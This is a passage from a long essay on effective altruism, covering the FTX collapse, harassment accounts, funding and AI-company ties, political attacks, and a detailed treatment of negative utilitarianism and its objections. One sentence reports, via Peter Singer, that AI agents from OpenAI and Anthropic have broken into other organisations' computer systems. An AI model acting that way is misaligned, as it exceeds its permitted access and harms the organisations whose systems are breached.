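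Britain's Charity Commission (2024) found no improper conduct by the trustees of Effective Ventures. But two of them, who have since resigned, had links to the FTX Foundation, and it was not always clear which body they were acting for. The charity also had no formal process for identifying conflicts of interest.

Neither inquiry published an account of how leaders had handled the warnings about Bankman-Fried. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the board of Effective Ventures in 2023, thinks some leaders made serious mistakes before and after the collapse. *We need an independent investigation*, a 2024 post on the EA Forum, quotes her call for an inquiry "done externally and shared publicly".

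In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, an early Alameda employee defends the people who left in 2018. He points out that they quit before FTX existed, so they could not have known first-hand how it treated its customers. TIME also reports that none of them foresaw a fraud on this scale. But a person can have reason to stop vouching for someone without predicting a fraud. If TIME's sources are right, several former colleagues told MacAskill that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, and MacAskill later recommended him without reservation.

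That was a failure of individual judgement, but the organisations made it more likely, because people with a complaint about Bankman-Fried had to take it to his friends and, later, to people whose projects he funded. Another early employee, who did not speak up, told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in EA discouraged complaints from anyone who hoped to work at an EA organisation.

### Did the ideas lead to the fraud?

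Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement and is now among its harshest critics, thinks they did. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) describes earning to give as allowing people to work even for what MacAskill himself called "immoral organizations" if their donations do enough good. The same reasoning seems to permit fraud if the donations are large enough.

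Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* reports that, after FTX collapsed, MacAskill said Bankman-Fried had not lived by the morals of effective altruism. MacAskill's definition of EA rules out violating side-constraints, which are moral limits on how people may pursue good ends, and stealing from customers clearly violates one. A strict consequentialist accepts no such constraints, but can still say that the fraud was wrong because its likely results were terrible.

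Both replies defend the principle, but neither addresses Karnofsky's worry that some people who set out to maximise the good will stop being honest. A single fraud is consistent with that worry but does not show how often such dishonesty occurs, and many frauds have had nothing to do with philosophy.

The ideas may also have affected how leaders treated a rich donor. Someone who expected $1 billion in donations and thought there was a 20% chance that the warnings were serious might have counted on $800 million. But that calculation leaves out the harm if the warnings were serious, when customers lose their savings, charities have to return grants, and people stop trusting everyone who vouched for the donor. Expected value requires counting those losses, so the mistake would lie in how people used the method. A method that is easy to misuse when someone is offering you money still needs safeguards,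 and Effective Ventures had no formal process for spotting conflicts of interest.

Most effective altruists who answered a survey in December 2022 blamed the institutions more than the ideas. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people and reports what share of them said the crisis had given them concerns about each of the following:

| Subject | Share with concerns |
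|---|---|
| Central EA organisations | 58% |
| The community and its norms | 55% |
| Leaders of those organisations | 48% |
| EA principles or philosophy | 25% |

Nearly a third of respondents had substantially lost trust in EA leaders or public figures. Respondents who favoured longtermist causes were less concerned about all four subjects.

A year later, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) found that average satisfaction with the community had fallen slightly further, from 6.99 to 6.77 out of 10. Almost a third of respondents had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. These surveys probably understate the damage, because people who had left the movement in disgust were unlikely to fill them in.

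### Accounts of sexual harassment

In February 2023 TIME published the accounts of seven women connected to the movement, who described harassment, coercion and sexual assault. They blamed the community as well as the men, because it was mostly male and its members' professional, social and romantic lives overlapped so much. Later that month a trustee of Effective Ventures resigned and apologised for his own past conduct towards one of the women. The Centre for Effective Altruism commissioned a survey on harassment, which Moss and his colleagues circulated alongside their own survey.

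Of the 304 people who told Moss and his colleagues why they were dissatisfied with the community, 3% named harassment scandals as a very important reason, compared with 13% for FTX. The low figure for harassment is not very reassuring, because most effective altruists are men and women driven out by harassment would probably not have answered. The most common complaint, which 38% mentioned, was about justice and diversity, including sexism and the community's response to it.

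The seven accounts raise a serious question about EA organisations, because reporting someone is much harder when he may also influence your job, your grant and your friendships. Mac Aulay's experience at Alameda is an extreme example of that dependence. Her visa was tied to the firm, so she had to leave the country when she broke with Bankman-Fried. Seven accounts cannot show whether harassment is more common in EA than in other young, mostly male communities, and they have no bearing on whether people should give effectively.

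### Who holds the money

FTX's collapse left the movement more dependent on its largest remaining funder, Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A project that loses its support may find no other EA funder of similar size, so staff at funded projects have a reason not to offend Coefficient Giving.

Jacobin, a socialist magazine, published figures in November 2026 on how Coefficient Giving spent its money in 2025. They can be compared with Moore's rough breakdown of the effective giving network:

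| Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants | Jacobin's count | Moore's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $840 million | about $1 billion |
| Long-term or catastrophic risks | $490 million (58%) | about $500 million (50%) |
| Global health | $150 million (18%) | about $350 million (35%) |

Jacobin's and Moore's figures for spending on catastrophic risks are nearly the same, but their figures for health differ by $200 million. Jacobin used an online database of EA grants, and its total is about $160 million lower than Moore's. If the missing grants were mostly for health, that would explain most of the gap, but only Coefficient Giving's records could confirm it. On either count, the largest funder spends much more on catastrophic risks than on health.

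Jacobin mainly objects that much of this money goes to other effective altruists, through a growing number of AI safety conferences, think tanks and fellowships. It says the movement has become a "playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group. Malaria charities also mostly employ people who care about malaria, so paying people who share your concerns is not corrupt in itself. But GiveWell can estimate how many deaths malaria nets prevent, whereas nobody can observe how much a fellowship reduces the risk from AI. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell a good grant from a comfortable job for a friend. To support the charge, critics would need to show that grant-makers turn down better-qualified outsiders. Funders could respond by letting independent reviewers compare the applications.

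Jacobin adds that AI safety fails the movement's own test for choosing problems. It says the problem is not tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe, and not neglected, because the AI company Anthropic has begun selling shares to the public at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. But that valuation doesn't show how much is spent on making AI safe, just as a boom in coal mining wouldn't show that research on pollution was well funded. Jacobin also says that much safety research makes AI systems more capable, a complaint effective altruists have made too. If they are right, some of these grants may increase the danger they are meant to reduce.

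Effective Ventures has also spent heavily on itself. In 2021 it bought Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century manor house in Oxfordshire, to host conferences. Torres, who drew public attention to the purchase, compares EA's leaders to televangelists who preach modesty and live in luxury. A £17 million ($21.5 million) grant unrelated to FTX paid for the house, according to Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted 'diligently' after FTX collapse*. At the $3,700 per life that GiveWell estimated for the Ituri nets, the grant could have saved about 5,800 lives. That overstates the cost, because the house could be resold, and Effective Ventures later put it on the market. But in the meantime the charity couldn't use the money for anything else and had to pay for upkeep.

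Torres also says, citing a whistleblower at a public relations firm, that MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote his 2022 book while he spoke on television about giving away half his income. A publicity budget is not personal income, so both could be true without hypocrisy. But MacAskill asks how much good other people's spending does, so it is fair to ask whether the publicity did as much good as $10 million of bed nets.

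### Ties to AI companies

In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI, which later created ChatGPT. Anthropic has closer links to the movement. Scribner (2026) notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had EA ties, though neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. Torres still calls the company "basically an EA organization" and says Dario Amodei was among the very first effective altruists.

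Torres expects Anthropic's share sale to bring EA many billions of dollars. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion and shareholders gave away 1% of that, EA would receive $15 billion, more than seven times what the whole network moved in 2025. Some of the people who judge how dangerous AI companies are would then depend for funding on the share price of one of those companies.

Effective altruists at these companies can reply that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful people should be among those building it. They may be right, but they could also become rich by acting on that belief. Declaring their financial interests would let outsiders decide how far to trust each person's judgement, though it would not settle who is right.

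### Attacks from the right

Few politicians paid EA much attention until 2026. That September, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned about advanced AI and called for slower development. President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and the Department of War, as his administration calls the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reports that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused them of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, one of his department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused groups linked to effective altruism of forming a "Doomer Industrial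 Complex" to lobby for rules that would handicap America against its rivals.

Nolan and Forlini see the campaign as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before Congress turns them into law. It does not seem to have worked so far. In a recent *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Whether Sacks is right about regulation depends on how dangerous AI is and what the rules would cost, not on whether effective altruists support them.

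Other conservatives object on moral grounds. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) accuses effective altruists of treating a father's special love for his daughter as an evolutionary defect. This criticism of the ideas applies only to the strictest versions. MacAskill and Chappell let people meet their obligations to their families first. In December, Atwell (2026) also attacked effective altruism in *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism*, a column for the conservative site Townhall.

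### Attacks from the left

Writers on the left mostly object to EA's closeness to wealth. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in the *New Republic* article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite took up EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Torres calls EA "a dangerous cult". Scharpf (2026), an economist who founded a health organisation, makes a similar complaint in the *Fortune* article *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, and reminds effective altruists that they did not invent cost-effective philanthropy.

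The two sides contradict each other about whom effective altruists care about. The White House memo says they put shrimp before families, and Pirate Wires says they care about strangers as much as their own children. Jacobin says their concern increasingly ends at other effective altruists. Moore's figures are evidence against the strong form of both charges. About half of the network's money goes to global health, which mostly helps poor families outside the movement, and about a tenth goes to animals of all kinds.

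They also disagree about AI. Sacks thinks effective altruists want to hold back the American AI industry, while Torres and Gyauch-Lewis see them as allies of the people getting rich from it. Both sides are partly right, because effective altruists do not all act together. Some helped found or fund AI companies, others want governments to restrain those companies, and a few have done both. It is much harder to believe that the whole movement is both sabotaging the AI industry and acting as a front for it.

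### Replies from inside the movement

Writing in October 2026, Singer called the administration's attacks bad faith. He contrasted the lives that EA donors have saved with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he says have probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. He also says that *The Economist* put EA on its cover that month as "this century's biggest idea", and that most people who know EA's principles support it. But people who choose to learn about a movement may be friendlier to it than others are, and a popular movement can still be wrong. Singer's comparison with the aid cuts is a powerful criticism of the administration, but we cannot judge from it whether EA's views on AI are correct.

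Singer's better argument is that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people want, and that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have since broken into other organisations' computer systems. These break-ins support the warning about control, though they fall far short of human extinction. Singer says he is not an "AI doomer". He is replying to the Trump administration and does not discuss the left's main complaints, which are about FTX and who controls the movement's money.

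Olvera argues that the public is judging EA by its loudest minority, the people who think AI is more likely than not to kill everyone. Most people she knows in AI safety work on narrower problems such as computer chips and cybersecurity. Many of the newer ones joined because they care about AI, without any interest in EA, and she thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement.

The 2024 survey and Coefficient Giving's grants both suggest that many effective altruists worry about AI, and Olvera does not claim otherwise. Someone can think AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and still make it a top priority, so Sacks is right that the concern is widespread even if Olvera is right that few expect the worst.

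She also suspects that many people who sound certain of doom privately think it less likely, and exaggerate to get others to act. If she is right, this is another case of the problem Karnofsky described, in which people are less than honest because they believe it will do more good. The public would also have good reason to discount their warnings, including the accurate ones.

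## What negative utilitarianism says, and the case for it

Karnofsky worried that effective altruists are trying to maximise something they do not agree about. Negative utilitarians are the clearest example of this disagreement. They accept most of the movement's methods, such as counting strangers equally, comparing causes and reasoning about expected value. But they give suffering more weight than happiness, or give happiness no weight at all, which can reverse the conclusions longtermists draw from the same figures.

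### From Popper to the EA movement

The idea goes back to remarks by the philosopher Karl Popper in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper thought that a suffering person has a direct moral claim on our help, and that there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is "doing well anyway". He also denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain.

Popper was thinking about politics, and he wanted governments to fight avoidable misery and leave the pursuit of happiness mostly to individuals. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* quotes his warning that the greatest happiness principle could easily become an excuse for a benevolent dictatorship.

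Karl Popper almost certainly never held negative utilitarianism (NU), though he is usually credited with it. The philosopher R. N. Smart named the view in 1958, while objecting that its followers would have to destroy the world to end suffering. According to Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Popper replied that he had only meant a rule of thumb for public policy. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, thought in *Negative utilitarianism* that a charitable reader should not attribute the theory to Popper.

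Others came closer to negative utilitarianism. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, though Popper had distrusted projects on such a utopian scale. In *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), the political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld defended a duty to relieve suffering alongside other moral duties. From 2006 Brian Tomasik published online essays on extreme suffering, wild animals and the far future, which many early effective altruists read. By 2013 Ord was surprised to find that some of his friends in the movement called themselves negative utilitarians.

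Tomasik co-founded the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale. Lukas Gloor wrote *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) there. Magnus Vinding, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, set out the fullest case in his book *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020). He starts from differences between happiness and suffering, and argues that it is wrong to create happiness when doing so causes suffering. The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering works on more immediate problems, such as access to morphine.

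Many of these writers prefer the name "suffering-focused ethics", which covers any moral view that gives priority to reducing suffering. Knutsson and Vinding include Buddhist ethics, views that combine a duty to reduce suffering with respect for people's rights, and views that apply only to public policy. They also include the view of the Swedish philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson, who held that it is wrong to benefit people with acceptable lives if doing so means that someone else dies, is degraded or suffers unbearably. Ohlsson's view doesn't require adding up benefits and harms across people.

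### Four versions

Let *S* be the total suffering in an outcome and *P* the total happiness. Classical utilitarians maximise *P* − *S*. Negative utilitarians choose differently, in one of four ways:

- **Strict NU:** minimise *S* and ignore *P*.
- **Lexical NU:** minimise *S*, and use *P* only to break ties. The name comes from the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.
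- **Lexical threshold NU:** no amount of *P* can outweigh suffering beyond some extreme level, but enough *P* can outweigh milder suffering.
- **Weak NU:** maximise *P* − *kS*, where *k* is greater than 1.

Suppose we must choose between outcome A, with 10 units of suffering and 40 of happiness, and outcome B, with 20 units of suffering and 100 of happiness.

| View | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
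|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 40 − 10 = 30 | 100 − 20 = 80 | B |
| Weak, *k* = 3 | 40 − 30 = 10 | 100 − 60 = 40 | B |
| Weak, *k* = 6 | 40 − 60 = −20 | 100 − 120 = −20 | Either |
| Weak, *k* = 10 | 40 − 100 = −60 | 100 − 200 = −100 | A |
| Strict or lexical | 10 units of suffering | 20 units of suffering | A |
| Lexical threshold | Depends on the kind of suffering | Depends on the kind of suffering | A or B |

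B has 60 more units of happiness than A and 10 more of suffering, so a weak negative utilitarian prefers A only if *k* exceeds 6. A third outcome, C, with 10 units of suffering and 100 of happiness, shows how the strict and lexical versions differ. A lexical negative utilitarian prefers C to A, while a strict one is indifferent between them.

On the threshold version, the choice depends on what kind of suffering each option contains. If all the suffering is headaches and disappointments, someone who weighs mild suffering and happiness equally will choose B. If only B includes a person being tortured, they will choose A, even if B had a million units of happiness. If only A includes the torture, they will choose B, even though B contains more suffering in total.

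The example assumes that we can measure happiness and suffering on the same scale. One way is to treat a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering as equal if the person who experiences both would find the combination neutral. A weak negative utilitarian then has to say that this combination is bad overall, though the person living through it disagrees. That is an odd claim about trade-offs within one life, but less odd when one person suffers so that another can enjoy themselves.

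Some people put suffering first without holding any of the four views. A classical utilitarian may think that relieving pain is usually cheaper than making contented people happier, a view Ord considers perfectly reasonable. They might give to the same charities as a negative utilitarian, but would switch if they found a cheap way to create a great deal of happiness.

### The Asymmetry

Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child certain to live in constant agony. Far fewer think a couple does something bad by deciding not to have a child who would be happy. The Asymmetry is the claim that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy life is not, in itself, good. On this view, creating a happy life can still be good for other reasons, such as when that person helps others.

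In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill replies that any good argument that creating a miserable life is bad would also support the view that creating a flourishing life is good. He asks readers to picture some happy children and imagine their lives continuing, full of love and accomplishment. He finds it intuitive that their existence makes the world at least a little better, even apart from their effects on others.

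Vinding answers that some arguments support only the first claim. Agony is a problem for the person in agony, but if a happy person never exists, nobody misses the happiness. He also thinks the example of the children is ambiguous, because they already exist. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry can agree that it is good for existing children to go on living, since death would frustrate their hopes and attachments. That person can still deny that there was any need to create children with those hopes.

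This answers MacAskill's claim about "any argument", but it will not persuade someone who thinks the absence of happiness matters even when nobody misses it. Knutsson and Vinding see nothing wrong with empty space, while MacAskill would see a missed chance for something wonderful. Neither side has an argument that should force the other to change its mind.

Someone can also accept the Asymmetry without being a negative utilitarian. Many defenders of person-affecting views let the happiness of existing people outweigh suffering but deny that adding happy people makes the world better. Even so, the Asymmetry alone would remove most of the value that Greaves and MacAskill see in preventing extinction, because almost everyone strong longtermists hope to benefit does not exist yet.

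### Whether happiness can make up for torture

Pearce holds that no amount of happiness enjoyed by some can justify the horrors of Auschwitz. Knutsson and Vinding argue for a similar view. They think that if a person in unbearable agony judges that nothing could make up for it, we should respect that judgement. Animals and small children cannot make such a judgement, but they have not agreed to the suffering either. Knutsson and Vinding also point out that we call it an emergency when people are in agony, but never when contented people could be happier.

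Many people find this view appealing when they read Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas". The citizens of Omelas enjoy nearly perfect lives, but their happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy room, starving and covered in sores. Some citizens learn this and leave. If they seem right to leave, perhaps no amount of happiness can make up for the child's suffering.

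Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, suggests instead that we may sympathise with those who leave, even though leaving does nothing for the child, because the city *uses* the child and people should not take part in that, whatever the totals of happiness and suffering. Mogensen then changes the story so that the child suffers in a distant country, for unrelated reasons, and nobody can help without destroying Omelas. He no longer feels that the city must be destroyed. Mayerfeld, discussing a similar case from William James, says that his own intuition stays the same after this change.

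Mogensen nevertheless finds a better argument for lexical threshold NU, one that does not depend on Omelas. It starts from two claims that many people find plausible:

1. However many excellent lives we add to the world, we make it worse if we also add enough lives that are not worth living.
2. Some number of lives of unrelieved torture, perhaps ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.

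Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number of slightly bad lives, say a million. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million slightly bad ones. That contradicts the second claim. So a single tortured life must be worse than *any* number of slightly bad lives.

If we added a vast number of excellent lives to the world, then by the first claim, adding enough slightly bad lives along with them would make the whole addition a change for the worse. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together, so adding it instead would also make the change one for the worse. Therefore, no number of excellent lives can make up for one tortured life.

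The proof also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are consistent, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it. Mogensen thinks it is reasonable to give up the first assumption, but that doing so does not help much, because a slightly weaker version of the conclusion still follows.

Mogensen does not say that we should accept the conclusion. A classical utilitarian will reject the second claim and say that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of torture. Others could reject the first, if they think some lives are so good that they would justify any number of slightly bad ones. Both replies are uncomfortable, but so is the conclusion. Billions more people will probably live and some will suffer terribly, so the conclusion seems to support human extinction, which Mogensen considers its greatest drawback. He adds that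 it concerns only which outcomes are better, and that we may have other reasons to preserve humanity.

Another objection is that people knowingly risk severe pain for things they value. Many women choose to have another child after a painful labour, and soldiers and miners accept a real chance of terrible injury. A defender of negative utilitarianism can reply that people who feel well cannot fully imagine agony, and that accepting a risk for yourself does not entitle you to impose it on someone else. The second reply is stronger, but it supports a rule about consent at least as well as the view that no amount of happiness can outweigh severe suffering.

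### Happiness as the absence of disturbance

Some suffering-focused writers deny that happiness has any value of its own that could offset suffering. In Gloor's version, tranquilism, an experience is as good as it can be when the person has no craving for it to be different. On this view, a delicious meal is good because it removes hunger, boredom or longing. Christoph Fehige argues similarly, in defending "antifrustrationism", that we have reason to avoid frustrated desires but none to create new desires in order to satisfy them.

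A thought experiment about addiction supports Fehige. Imagine a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful, and whose only effect is an intense desire for another dose the next morning. You have a lifetime's supply, so you will satisfy that desire every day. If satisfied desires were good in themselves, taking the drug would greatly improve your life, but hardly anyone believes it would. In 1980 Singer likewise compared creating an unsatisfied desire to entering a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the desire only cancels the debit.

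The drug example works less well against pleasure, because the drug gives none. Someone listening to music they love seems to have more than an absence of irritation. If tranquilism were true, a person in perfect, dreamless calm would be no worse off than the happiest person alive. One commenter on Knutsson and Vinding's introduction asks readers to choose, without knowing who they will be, between a life of immense joy with occasional bad days and a mediocre life with little pain or joy. The commenter expects most people to choose the joyful life.

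Knutsson and Vinding accept that people feel excitement and delight, but they deny that these feelings take anyone above a "flawless" state, in which nothing is wrong. They could add that a mediocre life is full of boredom and unmet wishes, so people who choose a joyful life over a mediocre one may only be choosing relief. To test their view fairly, we would have to offer delight to someone who is already perfectly content. Most people would probably still call the delight an improvement. Knutsson and Vinding disagree, but they say their concern for severe suffering does not depend on this view.

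### The very repugnant conclusion

The philosopher Derek Parfit observed in 1984 that if we add up welfare, enough lives that are barely worth living will be better than ten billion wonderful ones. He called this the repugnant conclusion. The *very* repugnant conclusion is that a world of wonderful lives can be worse than a world with any number of hellish lives, provided the second world also has enough lives that are barely worth living.

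Suppose, for example, that a wonderful life is worth 100 units, a hellish life is worth −100, and a barely good life is worth 0.1:

- The first world has 10 billion wonderful lives, worth 1 trillion units.
- The second world has 10 billion hellish lives, worth −1 trillion, and *N* barely good lives, worth 0.1 × *N*.
- The second world has the higher total if 0.1 × *N* is greater than 2 trillion, which means that *N* must be greater than 20 trillion.

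A classical utilitarian must therefore prefer the second world if it contains, say, 21 trillion barely good lives. Vinding reports that MacAskill himself considers this the strongest objection to his favoured view of population ethics.

Weak NU still implies the very repugnant conclusion. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the second world is better once it has more than 110 trillion barely good lives. Strict and lexical NU avoid the conclusion, and so does threshold NU if the hellish lives are bad enough. Someone who finds the conclusion intolerable therefore has a reason to prefer one of these more extreme versions to weak NU.

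Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears argue that every plausible view has some implication just as repugnant. Ajantaival (2022), in *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant*, constructs such an implication for negative utilitarians who add up suffering. They must approve of creating any number of hellish lives if this very slightly reduces the suffering of enough other people. For example, if each of 200,000 people suffered 0.001 units less, the total reduction of 200 units would outweigh creating one life with 100 units of suffering.

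Ajantaival replies that this is bad, but not as bad as what classical utilitarianism implies. The hellish lives at least reduce other people's suffering, whereas a classical utilitarian would create them to make comfortable people more comfortable. Under classical utilitarianism, each "barely good" life could also include torture, as long as slightly more bliss outweighs it. Lexical views that put unbearable suffering first have a milder problem, which is that they approve of any amount of bearable suffering if it prevents a single unbearable experience.

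These comparisons favour what Ajantaival (2021), in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, calls minimalist views, on which outcomes can be better only by containing fewer bad things. These views imply that nothing is lost by failing to create billions of wonderful lives. Ajantaival does not count this as a drawback, but a critic such as MacAskill would consider it one of the biggest. Ajantaival's argument that minimalist conclusions are less repugnant is reasonable if the reader already accepts the Asymmetry, but much weaker otherwise.

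### What people say in surveys

These arguments rely heavily on intuitions, and philosophers may have unusual ones. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants to find out what other people think (*Population ethical intuitions*, 2022).

In the first study, 474 Americans considered either a world of 1,000 people or the lives of people who were happy some of the time. Happiness felt like falling in love, and unhappiness felt like torture. On average, participants said that about 76% of the people in the world would have to be happy for it to be better than nothing, and that individuals would have to be happy 75% of the time. Both answers are roughly three parts happiness to one part suffering.

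The participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love, so Caviola and colleagues told another 278 people that the good and bad experiences were both mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average requirement fell to about 61%, or roughly 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51%, which is what a classical utilitarian would say. People seem to give suffering extra weight, but not much when they accept that the intensities are equal. In the earlier example, someone with *k* = 1.5 would choose B by a wide margin.

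Another experiment, with 356 people, used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss imaginable:

| Happy people at | Unhappy people at | Share who must be happy | Share on classical totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | 72% | just over 50% |
| +1 | −100 | 82% | just over 99% |
| +100 | −1 | 62% | just under 1% |
| +1 | −1 | 65% | just over 50% |

In the second row, 82 people are barely happy and 18 suffer the worst agony imaginable. The total is 82 − 1,800 = −1,718, yet the average participant thought a world with those proportions was good enough to exist. Participants therefore gave the most extreme suffering *less* weight than a classical utilitarian would. Apparently they were not treating the numbers on the scale as amounts of happiness and suffering.

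Participants also did not share the Asymmetry when asked about it directly. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), 157 people rated adding one extremely happy person to a neutral world at 5.06, and adding one extremely unhappy person at 3.08. Those ratings are almost equally far from the midpoint of 4. The result was similar when 369 new participants considered a world that was either empty or held 10 billion people. In an earlier study by Spears, only 15% of participants thought a future child's suffering, but not its happiness, was relevant to a couple's decision.

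In other surveys, people give suffering much more weight. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a small survey in which 45% of 99 people said they would not accept a minute of extreme suffering in exchange for any number of extra happy years. In a pilot for the Caviola study, 172 people imagined pushing a button to create a new world, and they typically said it would need about 100 happy people for each unhappy one to be worth creating. In another, people who read about a machine for creating people rated making an unhappy person at 1.4 out of 7 and making a happy person at 4.4, close to neutral.

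The wording of the question should not matter so much if people have settled views. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praises the research but notes that some of its results seem contradictory. For example, participants thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare, which classical and negative utilitarians would both reject. The surveys are therefore poor evidence for any exact theory. They do suggest that more than a few eccentrics give suffering extra weight, but most people give it far less than strict negative utilitarianism requires.

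### What changes in practice

A suffering-focused donor would try first to relieve the worst suffering, rather than to add the most years of healthy life. Knutsson and Vinding mention victims of extreme violence, people with agonising illnesses, the billions of animals in factory farms and the many more that suffer in the wild. Such a donor would probably want animals to get much more than the tenth of the network's money that Moore found they receive. The donor might also disagree with conservationists, because protecting a habitat allows the starvation and disease in it to continue.

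Negative utilitarianism also changes the case for bed nets. GiveWell counts the rest of a surviving child's life as a benefit. A strict negative utilitarian would count preventing the pain of malaria and the parents' grief, but not the child's later happiness.

The biggest change concerns the far future. Suffering-focused longtermists worry about s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. These could include the spread of factory farming or wild-animal suffering to other planets, or the creation of enormous numbers of suffering digital minds. If one in a billion of Greaves and MacAskill's 10²⁴ future people lived in constant agony, that would be 10¹⁵ lives, more than 100,000 times the number of people alive today. A classical utilitarian could still regard that future as very good, but someone who thinks happiness cannot make up for agony would regard it as the worst catastrophe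 in history.

People who work on s-risks face the same objections as other longtermists about tiny probabilities and results that nobody can check.

According to *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, how much weight someone puts on preventing extinction depends on two ratios. The first is how much happiness they think it takes to outweigh a unit of suffering (*k* in weak negative utilitarianism). The second is how much happiness they expect the future to contain per unit of suffering. If the second ratio is larger, they should expect the future to be good on balance.

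Suppose that humanity, if it survives, will have a future with 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. One project raises the chance of survival by one percentage point. Another costs the same and prevents 5% of the suffering, in a world where survival is already nearly certain. With these invented numbers, the projects are worth:

| Weight on suffering (*k*) | Raising the chance of survival | Preventing suffering |
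|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | −10 | 100 |

Preventing suffering becomes the better project once *k* passes about 1.7, long before survival stops being worth anything. So a donor with a fairly moderate view can still put s-risks ahead of extinction. But the donor's expectations about the future matter just as much. If the future held only 1 unit of suffering alongside its 1,000 units of happiness, *k* would have to exceed about 167 before the donor should switch to preventing suffering. Two people with the same moral view could therefore support opposite priorities because one is more hopeful about the future.

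## Objections to negative utilitarianism, and the replies

The oldest and best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that it leads to a conclusion most people find monstrous. A donor who gives suffering enough extra weight must regard human survival as a loss, even if most of the future is happy.

### The painless weapon

The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the objection in 1955 against his own view, which was that no amount of good can make up for some evils. Three years later R. N. Smart put it into English. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly, and argued roughly as follows:

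1. If only suffering counts, the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering.
2. If people live on, there will be at least some suffering before they die.
3. So the ruler ought to kill everyone.
4. But killing everyone would be wicked.
5. So it is false that only suffering counts.

Smart thought the same reasoning would justify single murders, because even a stab in the back usually hurts less than all the toothache and illness the victim would otherwise have had. The relatives would grieve, but on this view their sympathy for the victim would be irrational. To prevent public disorder, the state could issue licences to kill.

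The second step overlooks animals. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, points out that if only humans died, there would be room for more wild animals to suffer, and nobody left to help them. Smart's weapon would have to kill every sentient being and stop new ones from evolving. With that change, the objection applies to the four versions of NU as follows:

| Version | When a follower must use the weapon |
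|---|---|
| Strict | If anyone would otherwise suffer at all |
| Lexical | The same, because happiness only breaks ties |
| Lexical threshold | If anyone would otherwise suffer beyond the threshold |
| Weak | If future suffering, multiplied by *k*, would exceed future happiness |

The threshold version does little to avoid this objection, since people will almost certainly go on torturing each other. Classical utilitarians are like weak negative utilitarians with *k* = 1, so they too must use the weapon if they expect more suffering than happiness.

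### Killing everyone and replacing them

Knutsson defends NU by comparing it with its main rival, classical utilitarianism. In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson described an argument that classical utilitarians cannot object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy new people replace them. Knutsson adds a case he credits to Pearce, in which the world has become a paradise without suffering and someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. A classical utilitarian must approve of doing so. Knutsson concludes that Smart's weapon is not a reason to choose classical utilitarianism over NU.

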